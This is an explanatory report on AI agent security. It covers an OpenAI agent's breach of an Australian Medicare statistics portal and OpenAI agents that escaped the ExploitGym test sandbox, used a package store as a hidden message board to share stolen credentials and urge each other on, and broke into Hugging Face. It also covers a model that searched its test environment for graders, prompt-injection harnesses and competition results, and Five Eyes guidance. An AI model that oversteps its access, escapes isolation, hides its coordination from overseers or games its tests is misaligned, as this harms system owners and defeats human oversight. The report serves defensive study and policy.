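In its email, OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Services Australia said the agent had written files to an internal server, while OpenAI described only one.

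Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the information consisted of "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". The spokesperson said the models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI has also said it learned of the breach only in August.

Albanese agreed that the portal was not sensitive and that no personal information appeared to have leaked, but he called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". He was also angry about the delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said the government had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman, and that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

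Marles described the impact as relatively minor. He also said the agent's contact with three other websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared normal and involved only public information. According to the tabled documents, however, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare portal. Marles may be right that it obtained only public information from the institute, but trying to get non-public data is hardly normal use.

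The breach did little harm mainly because the portal was a standalone site that held totals, so an agent that got past the blocks found no patient files. Patil and colleagues recommend this kind of damage confinement, but here the limit came from the government's side rather than the agent's runtime. GoEX's own method of unlocking only the services a task calls for would not have helped much, because the task called for Australian health statistics and the portal was an obvious place to look.

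### What the review found, and what it missed

In July 2026 OpenAI's models also attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and several other sites. OpenAI then searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for similar behaviour and found the Medicare breach.

Log review is well suited to this kind of search. It found one intrusion among billions of runs, and the records were detailed enough for OpenAI to list what the model had read and written. Without those records, Services Australia might never have learned of the breach, because its own systems had not detected it. But OpenAI started looking only after a different accident, and its normal monitoring had not brought the Medicare breach to anyone's attention. At the depot's limit of £20,000 a day, a 54-day gap would allow a loss of more than £1 million.

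The review could not reverse the breach either. Services Australia can delete a test file, but nobody can make information private again once an outsider has copied it. The review also could not establish what had happened on the server. OpenAI's statement that it "found no evidence" of access to personal information is reliable only if its logs are complete, and the company had an interest in the answer. The government therefore began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency.

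Other post-action checks might have worked faster. When the portal's internal program files came back as a tool result, a screen could have stopped the run, because no question about medicine spending needs such files. On the government's side, software that compares a server's files with the expected list could have detected the new file on the same day. Both suggestions rely on hindsight. Screening billions of runs would also raise false alarms, and OpenAI would have to decide how many of them to have people examine.

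The public announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took about 54 days to detect the breach and another 29 to report it. The government then took 14 days to check the report, pass it upwards and tell the public. OpenAI held the records for most of the 97 days.

The government's own response was still slow for a security problem. The email went unread for about 35 hours, and the agency began its checks on the Monday, after a weekend. The officials responsible for national cyber incidents and AI safety learned of the breach nine days after the email. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between the detection of a weakness and its use by attackers had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. On that estimate, anyone else who had found the portal's weakness over the summer had ample time to use it.

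### Australia's response

Gallagher asked for the portal's data to move to the government's newer, better-protected open-data site. Officials said departments had orders to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Weeks before the breach, the Department of Home Affairs had already told agencies to fix long-neglected security basics, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

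A taskforce also reviewed how the government handles cyber incidents that AI causes. It published 18 recommendations on 10 November, and the government accepted all of them. Many ask officials to consider a measure, and the review itself creates no new legal duties. The main proposals are:

- mandatory reporting, within a set time, when AI models misbehave or agents cause cyber incidents
- criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation
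- a possible separate offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm
- AI training for agency staff, stronger basic defences and fewer government systems that anyone can reach from the internet
- a check of national crisis plans, by the end of 2026, for ways in which AI could change the hazards they cover

The reporting duty would shorten only part of the delay in the Medicare case. If the law gave companies three days from discovery, OpenAI would have reported the breach on about day 57 instead of day 83, but discovery would still have taken 54 days. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a careless company no reason to look harder for breaches, and might reward it for looking less. The possible offence of failing to prevent harm addresses this better, because a court could ask whether regular monitoring was a reasonable step.

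Albanese also announced a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies with the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government of incidents rapidly. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises The Guardian, adds that the government is considering requirements to manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changes in the rules. Controls during development matter most for a case like this one, because the agent was an internal model that OpenAI had not released, and rules that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it.

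How well the law works could depend partly on its penalties and its reporting deadline, whose length is still unclear. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties. This would encourage honesty, but it could also let a company escape punishment for poor monitoring by reporting quickly. Albanese said national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out a proper way to notify the government, so the next warning should not be sent to a public inbox.

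OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty for the June breach. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It is unclear whether the breach was a crime, since existing law deals with people and companies, and no person chose to break into the portal. Burke wants criminal law to account for what AI systems do, so that nobody can escape blame by claiming not to have known "the computer was loaded".

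OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, and until it passes, the companies decide whether to disclose such breaches.

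## Test harnesses that attack agents

The depot's risk register used a guess of 1% for the chance that a hostile email succeeds. A test harness is software that attacks an agent while it works through set tasks and scores what it does. Testing the agent this way can replace the guess with a measurement. Several of the teams that built policy checks measured them on one such harness, AgentDojo.

### What a harness contains

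A harness for the depot agent would start with simulated copies of the mail server, stock records, purchasing system and dispatch system, filled with invented data so that no real goods leave the depot. It would include ordinary tasks, such as reordering brake pads, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect security score. It would also include attacker goals, such as sending good parts to a false address, and places to plant hostile text, such as the body of a supplier's email.

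The last part is the scorer, which inspects the simulated dispatch record after the run. Reading the agent's final message isn't enough, because a hijacked agent may tell the storekeeper that it has dealt with the mail and not mention the crate.

AgentDojo follows this plan. In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, describe four simulated workplaces and pair every ordinary task with every attacker goal in the same workplace:

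| Workplace | Tools | Ordinary tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office files and email | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack messaging | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Other researchers can add tasks, attacks and defences. By 2026 the number of pairs had passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

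Each task comes with a short function that compares the environment before and after the run to check whether the agent did the job. Each attacker goal has a similar function, which might check for a transfer to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the scorer, because hidden text that hijacks the agent could hijack the scorer too. This means somebody has to write every check by hand.

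The harness measures the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when it is not under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate.

In 2024 no model completed more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases when the planted message named the user and the model correctly. Getting either name wrong cut this to about 23%. Attack success also varied by workplace and goal, from 92% in the Slack tasks to 0% for one travel goal, which failed because it needed two unrelated actions and the agent usually did only one.

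More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task for the same reason they fail at the user's. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the agent is incompetent, so a buyer has to consider it alongside the agent's score on ordinary tasks.

### New attacks on the same model

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests built on AgentDojo. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

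CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others that they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about the environment.

Both tests used the same model, so the 11% mostly measured how strong the old attacks were. On the UK toolkit's scale, a chance of 11% has a likelihood score of 2 and 81% has a score of 5. With an impact of 5, the risk score in the depot's register would rise from 10 to the maximum of 25 only because the testers had written better attacks.

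CAISI also added attacker goals that AgentDojo lacked, including running an untrusted program, sending out all of a user's files, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. Across five goals of very different severity, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by goal. Running a malicious script was both easy to achieve and dangerous. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it, since one success would do much more harm than a stray email. Because success rates and harm differ between goals, a risk register needs a separate row for each.

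The average attack success rate across the five goals rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work on a later try, and attackers will keep trying if they can send more emails for free.

### Inspect and PyRIT

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, fixed bugs in AgentDojo and connected it to Inspect, a general framework for testing language models that the UK institute released in 2024. NIST has published the code as *AgentDojo-Inspect*. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a solver that runs the model or agent on them, and a scorer, so a team can change the model and keep everything else the same.

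Developers also use the framework for tests other than hijacking. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the makers of Beam, an open-weight model, ran agents on biology tasks through Inspect. Each agent worked in an isolated environment, and on one of the tasks each attempt was limited to 800 messages and two and a half hours. When the developers read the logs, they found that Beam had searched its environment for files that looked like graders or expected answers. It found none, but the test would be worthless if an agent could read or change the scorer, so the depot should run its scorer on a separate machine.

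PyRIT, which Microsoft released as open-source software in 2024, generates variations of an attack, sends them to the system under test and scores the replies. It can also carry on a conversation, adapting its messages to the replies. A security team could use PyRIT to look for new attacks, then rerun the successful ones in Inspect on every new version of the agent.

### Ten tries at the depot

Suppose a harness finds that a hostile email makes the depot agent release a shipment in 10% of attempts. If an attacker sends ten such emails and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, by the same arithmetic as in the risk register.

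Published results from repeated attacks usually come out lower than this formula predicts. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives figures for newer models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The "if independent" column below applies the formula to the success rate for one try:

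| Model under attack | One try | Number of tries | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five goals | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The likely reason is that the rate for one try is an average over easy and hard cases. Attacks on an easy case succeed early, so further tries add nothing, while attacks on a hard case may never succeed. The same could be true at the depot. Suppose the storekeeper gives the agent a broad instruction on half the days and a narrow one on the other half, and a hostile email succeeds 20% of the time on broad days and never on narrow days. The average is still 10%. But if the attacker sends all ten emails on one day, the chance of at least one success is half of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 45%.

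The attempts are also not independent if the attacker refines the emails after each refusal, which can work in the attacker's favour. The depot can limit this by having the runtime hold all mail from a sender after one refused call. The attacker then gets fewer tries and learns less from them, at least until they change address.

The 65% figure is still reasonable for planning, as long as nobody treats it as a forecast. The depot would do better to measure success over ten tries directly.

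### What the public competitions found

A team that writes its own attacks finds only the weaknesses it can think of, so public competitions pay many people to look for others. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a large one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors, and described it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, reports the results of a follow-up competition that tested 13 newer models.

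| | 2025 competition | Successor, published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The similar rates in the table don't mean that agents were equally secure in both. The 2025 participants could attack by chatting with the agent directly or by planting text in material it read. Those in the successor could only plant text, and usually had to hide the attack from the user as well.

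In 2025 participants got every model to carry out every kind of forbidden behaviour at least once. Planted text succeeded in an average of 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct chat. The depot is exposed to the more successful method, because outsiders can't talk to its agent but any of them can send it mail. Automated judges scored the attempts first, and experts from the UK and US institutes settled appeals.

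Gray Swan then made 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models broke their rules on nearly all behaviours. The rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. Larger or more capable models were not consistently safer.

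The successor tested concealment because a user normally sees only the agent's final message. In one scenario, the planted text makes an email assistant mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the final message showed any sign of the attack. Thirty-two of the 41 scenarios used both checks. Using a model as judge loses some of AgentDojo's protection against a hijacked scorer, but code can't easily tell whether a summary is misleading.

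Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against using these rates to judge how secure a real deployment is. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers rarely have. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so effort was uneven, and a few skilled participants had a large effect on the results. Still, a 0.5% rate would matter for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day.

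The most useful result for a buyer is how well attacks on one model work on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks on a strong model therefore make a demanding test for a weak one, but a model can pass a test made from attacks on weak models and still be easy to break. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that the large differences in robustness between models can help organisations choose among them, since more capable models were not consistently more robust.

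Another contest, in March and April 2026, set attacking programs against defending ones. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes 21 attackers and 20 defenders, all built on the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The two scoring rounds had 18,422 battles, each of up to ten exchanges, on 21 scenarios that the entrants had not practised on. When the organisers ran their own basic attacker against their own basic defender, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% in nine, including three where none succeeded. Because the scenarios differed so much, the depot could learn very little about its own scenario from an average.

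### Scoring a whole sequence of actions

If a test records only whether the attacker's goal was achieved, an agent that ignored the planted text gets the same score as one that stopped a step short of that goal. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), by Zhu and Yang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, proposes TrajRed, a method that scores the agent's intermediate steps.

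For each attacker goal, TrajRed uses a reference list of the tool calls that would achieve it, in order. The score is the fraction of this list that the agent completes in order, starting from the first call, even if it makes other calls in between. Suppose a thief wants the depot agent to look up a part, order more of it and then release the whole stock to a false address. If the agent stops after ordering the part, the score is 2/3. An ordinary harness would record a failed attack, although the agent has placed an unwanted order.

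The score also gives an automatic attacker more to learn from than a pass-or-fail result, because complete successes are rare at first. TrajRed trains a model to prefer the rewordings that took the agent further down the list.

Zhu and Yang tested TrajRed on AgentDojo with small open models, using cases that they had kept out of the training:

| Method | Attack success rate | Average progress along the list |
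|---|---|---|
| Best fixed attack | 21.3% | 33.7% |
| Best earlier automatic method | 34.9% | 41.9% |
| TrajRed | 41.8% | 46.6% |

These figures are averages that weight the four workplaces equally, so the 16 Slack test cases together count as much as the 82 office ones. Counting every case equally gives about 29% for TrajRed and 25% for the best earlier method, a smaller gain than in the averages.

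The progress score is most informative when it differs from the success rate. When Zhu and Yang attacked Gemma, a model from another family, the success rate fell from 41.8% to 29.3%, but average progress only changed from 46.6% to 45.2%. The planted text still got Gemma a long way through the attack, so a later version that is better at multi-step work might complete it.

The score, which is the share of the attack's reference steps that the agent completes, can count work on the user's own task as progress towards the attack. In one of Zhu and Yang's examples, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages, while the attacker wants it to collect the messages from every channel and post them on a website. The reference steps for the attack are one call to list the channels, four to read them and one to post. An agent that completed five of the six steps scored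 0.833, which Zhu and Yang present as partial progress by the attack. An agent that had never seen the attacker's planted text would probably make the same five calls, because it has to read the channels to count the messages. To correct for this, a tester could also run each task without an attack and subtract that score from the score under attack.

The reference list is also a weakness, because an attack that reaches the goal by a different route may get a low progress score. The harness therefore still needs the ordinary check on the final result. For the depot agent, the list would be useful mainly for deciding where to put a control. If most failed attacks stop just before the release, nearly all of the protection depends on the approval step there.

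### Why scores age

A harness tests only the attacker goals that someone has included. AgentDojo did not test whether an attack could make an agent run an untrusted program until CAISI added that test. The depot's team would think of false addresses, but might not think of an email that makes the agent order the wrong parts from an approved supplier.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the attacker random goals. In its 100 scenarios, the planted text has to make the agent call a tool unrelated to its task, such as a health-tracking tool while it is booking a tutor. Most of these calls are harmless, so the test measures whether the model obeys text that it should treat as data, without help from its knowledge of what is dangerous. A model might obey a harmless instruction and still refuse a harmful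 one, so the results may overstate the risk of theft. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can sometimes build a harmful act out of steps that look harmless.

An old score is poor evidence of an agent's security. By mid-2025, the fixed attacks in benchmarks such as AgentDojo had mostly stopped working on leading models. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from Gray Swan's competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A buyer who saw only these scores could wrongly conclude that prompt injection was nearly solved.

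Kurakin and colleagues then attacked seven models with AI agents that adapted to the results of earlier attempts and had up to 320 tries per scenario. The strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 34 of the 100 scenarios against a copy of itself, which was the most resistant target. Against each of the other six models, it succeeded in 90 to 99 of the 100.

The choice of attacker mattered as much as the choice of target. Within 150 tries, the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash broke Gemini 4 Argon in none of the scenarios, while Argon broke itself in 13. Today's scores will also get worse when stronger attackers arrive.

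Argon also gained more from extra tries than it would have if every try had the same chance of success. In that case, 13 successes within 150 tries would mean about 26 within 320, but there were 34. With only 100 scenarios, some of the difference could be luck, but it is what one would expect from an attacker that learns.

Google DeepMind switched off the filters and other protections that normally surround its models, so a Gemini product should do better than these figures. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with the protections of Google's commercial service switched on, a different attacker still succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 tries, and an already public adaptive attack succeeded in 2.

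Models are also improving. According to Schneier, attackers given 15 tries broke Claude Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time in a July 2026 benchmark, less often than attackers given one try broke GPT 5.6 Sol. Schneier thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The Google DeepMind results fit this view, since the newest model did far better than the others but still failed a third of the scenarios.

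The depot should record the date, the attacker and the number of tries with each score, and the head of dispatch should expect the score to go out of date. The depot should test again whenever the model, the tools or the best available attacker changes.

### Military testing

The US Department of Defense has made some of its testing public, but the published work says little about agents that call tools.

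In early 2024 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid members of the public to find bias in an open-source chatbot. It then ran a crowd-sourced red-teaming pilot in military medicine with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. They reported over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases.

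The choice of testers was sensible, because a clinician can recognise a dangerous summary that a security specialist would accept, just as a storekeeper would notice brake pads for the wrong lorry. But without the number of attempts, nobody can work out a success rate from the 800 findings or tell whether a later version is better. In the uses tested, a person also reads the output before anything happens, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that releases shipments on its own.

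The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions, using physical, cyber and electronic-warfare methods as well as attacks on the AI itself. It focuses on autonomous ground and air vehicles. Sensor input can mislead such a vehicle, much as an email can mislead the depot agent, but a harness like AgentDojo has no equivalent of radio jamming or a painted road sign.

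SABER covers a gap in the public harnesses. Every attack on AgentDojo or in the competitions took place in a simulation, where the tools always work and the attacker can only write text. A real enemy could cut the depot's connection to its dispatch officer while sending the hostile email.

The armed forces have good reason to keep successful attacks secret, since an enemy could use them, but they need not keep the totals secret. Dziemian and colleagues published the number of attempts and successes in their competition, gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the UK and US institutes. They released only 95 attack texts to the public, none of which had worked on any of the commercial models.

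## Guidance from the Five Eyes cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published joint advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies expect filtering to reduce the danger of prompt injection only partly, which is close to the view of David C, who works for the UK centre.

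Agents run on ordinary computers and networks, so the agencies want organisations to protect them under their existing security rules and add measures for what is new about agents. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, because dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

### Five categories of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

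Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the scenario, a procurement agent can reach the finance system, email and contracts, and the organisation reviewed this access only once, when it installed the agent. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The attack takes longer to detect because, in the logs, a trusted agent appears to be doing its job.

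Design and configuration risks come from how people set the system up. For example, a customer support agent receives broad permissions at start-up and keeps relying on them. When an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, the agent can still use account functions that should require a fresh check each time. Weak barriers between agents then let the attacker reach billing and refunds. The depot could make the same mistake if its runtime checks permissions only at the start of a session, because a rule that withdraws the release tool after the agent reads outside mail would then have no effect.

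The agencies illustrate behaviour risks with an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. An insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. The example is odd because the agent did what it was told and narrower permissions would have stopped it. A clearer example from the same category involves no attacker. An agent that has to maximise a system's uptime meets its target by turning off security updates to avoid restarts.

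Structural risks come from connecting agents with each other and with outside tools. In the scenario, a small coordination flaw makes several agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which others treat as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise a second agent.

Accountability risks arise when nobody can explain what went wrong. For example, several agents might jointly approve a mistaken payment. Because each agent made part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, investigators struggle to find the faulty component or the person responsible.

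The five categories overlap. The depot's hostile email exploits excessive access (privilege) and a poor separation of tools (design), and the agencies list prompt injection itself under behaviour. A team can use the categories to help find risks, but they make poor headings for a register because each risk should have one row and one owner.

### What the agencies recommend

The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. The agencies do not rank these practices, unlike Singapore's register, which ranks its controls in three levels.

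The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a trusted registry, and they want organisations to refuse access to unregistered agents. An agent should hold only the access its task requires, use temporary credentials for powerful actions, and never change its own privileges. A central service should check the agent's authority at every request, much as the Open Agent Passport does.

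The agencies advise that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval, such as system resets, connections out of the network and the deletion of critical records. Requests to delete logs should wait for a person too, which would have stopped the insider in the patching scenario. Several agents may jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, but high-stakes actions also need a person's approval.

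Approval by several agents is a weak safeguard if they run on the same model, since they may all make the same mistake. In the agencies' own structural scenario, agents believe information that other agents made up. The agencies give no advice on keeping human approvers attentive, although most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

The agencies recommend that logs cover tool calls, messages between agents and changes to privileges, in a form people can read, and that agents have no write access to them. They concede that such logs grow very large and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find. They therefore also recommend live monitoring, using software that can raise an alert or pause the agent. The software should compare the agent's current goal with the approved one, and its stated intentions with its actions.

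The agencies say organisations should run an agent in an isolated environment and attack it before putting it into service. They should test it at several levels of autonomy, with and without tools and internet access. They should also sample several responses to the same prompt, because one response may not show everything the agent can do. CAISI's tests support this, as repeating each attack raised the average success rate. The agencies also want regular tests of whether an agent can get around its own safeguards.

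The agencies give less detailed advice on reversing an agent's actions. They advise organisations to keep earlier versions of an agent so that they can return to one that behaved well, and to be able to audit and reverse its work after a task. They also say an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. But restoring an earlier version of the depot agent doesn't bring back a crate it has released, and the agencies offer no equivalent of the undo methods in GoEX or STRATUS. The depot would still need its own arrangement, such as keeping releases provisional until the lorries load.

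### Low-risk tasks first

The agencies' main advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access. They conclude that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency in their plans. At the depot, this would mean accepting an afternoon's delay to every shipment so that a bad one could be cancelled.

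The word "only" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. In their conclusion the agencies advise "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies moving on to others, and many of the practices they recommend concern high-stakes actions. They also note in their first sentence that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. The most sensible reading is that the limit is temporary and that the stricter controls are for organisations that go beyond it.

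The agencies do not define "low-risk" either. Even looking up stock may count as sensitive at a military depot, because an enemy could use a list of missing parts to work out which vehicles are off the road. Yet this seems the safest of the depot agent's four tools, since it changes nothing.

### The Australian notice of July 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack software to retrieve a hidden answer. The environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got online through a previously unknown flaw in the program that fetched software packages for them. They then searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers.

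Three days later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the incident that repeated the main points of the joint guidance: minimum permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, monitoring, logging, adversarial testing, isolation and gradual deployment. It also called agents a potential "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. Its advice on tasks was milder than in May, as it dropped the word "only" and said that organisations should begin with "lower-risk use cases before expanding autonomy".

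The directorate stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off for the test, so the episode did not reflect normal deployment. That is a fair point for customers of OpenAI's products, but it is less reassuring to anyone whose systems an internal model might reach. Five weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare statistics portal, and the Australian government did not yet know about it.

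OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) gives enough detail to compare the incident with the guidance. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used the package store as a message board to share stolen credentials and divide up the work. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

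The agencies had warned about hidden channels between agents 11 days before the first message appeared on the board. But they expected an attacker to cause the problem by compromising one agent, and in this case no outsider was involved.

OpenAI already had versions of two of the recommended controls, isolation and monitoring. The isolation failed at its one opening, the package store. A team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July did not know about the board. Agents broke into Hugging Face days later, and OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July. Somebody needed to pass the May observation to people with the authority to stop the runs, and more logging would not have solved that problem.

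The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with interim advice on 20 August and is still working on formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wants every organisation to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

### Whom the guidance binds

The joint guidance is not binding. The agencies address it to government, critical infrastructure and industry, and they describe it in a disclaimer as general material. In its press release, the NSA (2026) counts the defence sector as part of critical infrastructure and says organisations there "are encouraged" to adopt the measures.

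Armed forces are therefore among the intended readers, but the guidance has no separate rules for classified networks. The NSA was more specific about its readers in 2024, when it published a sheet on deploying AI systems securely. The announcement, carried by the US defence information centre CSIAC, names owners of National Security Systems (the US government's classified and military systems) as intended readers.

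Australia has since gone further. The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) added several controls for agents to its *Information security manual*, a large set of numbered security controls for computer systems. Each agent should have a unique identity and an entry in a register that lists its owner, purpose, credentials, tools and permissions. An earlier control on having AI applications flag risky actions for approval has been revised, and organisations should now require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action.

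The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) gives the exact wording of the controls on tools and marks them as applying to systems at every level from non-classified to TOP SECRET. Agents should have the minimum set of tools, and organisations should log every tool call centrally. Outside content should be treated as untrusted even after filtering.

Another control limits each tool call to what both the user and the agent may do. If the storekeeper has no right to release shipments, the agent can't release one while working for the storekeeper, even if it has the release tool. This stops users from gaining extra permissions through the agent. It does not stop a hostile email from triggering a release when the agent is working for the dispatch officer, who may release shipments. David C's rule covers that case because it limits the agent to the privileges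 of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

The manual's legal force is limited too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) says that no organisation has to comply with the manual unless legislation or a lawful direction compels it. Yet iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* describes the manual as mandatory for government agencies. That obligation probably comes from government policy. Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the federal departments, must comply with that framework. Even so, organisations select and tailor the manual's controls for each system.

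### No measure of readiness

The agencies recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or cut back. They don't state what result would justify either decision, and none of their practices includes a maximum attack success rate, a minimum period of supervised work or an acceptable number of errors. A blog post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre comes closest to a test. According to Steelwise's *What NCSC said this month*, it tells organisations not to deploy an agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain. But it doesn't specify how well an organisation must be able to contain an agent before deploying it.

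The agencies' reason is that the available tests are immature. Small changes in wording can alter a result, results vary by scenario, and tests only partly reflect real conditions. Reliable validation is therefore "nearly impossible". They add that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

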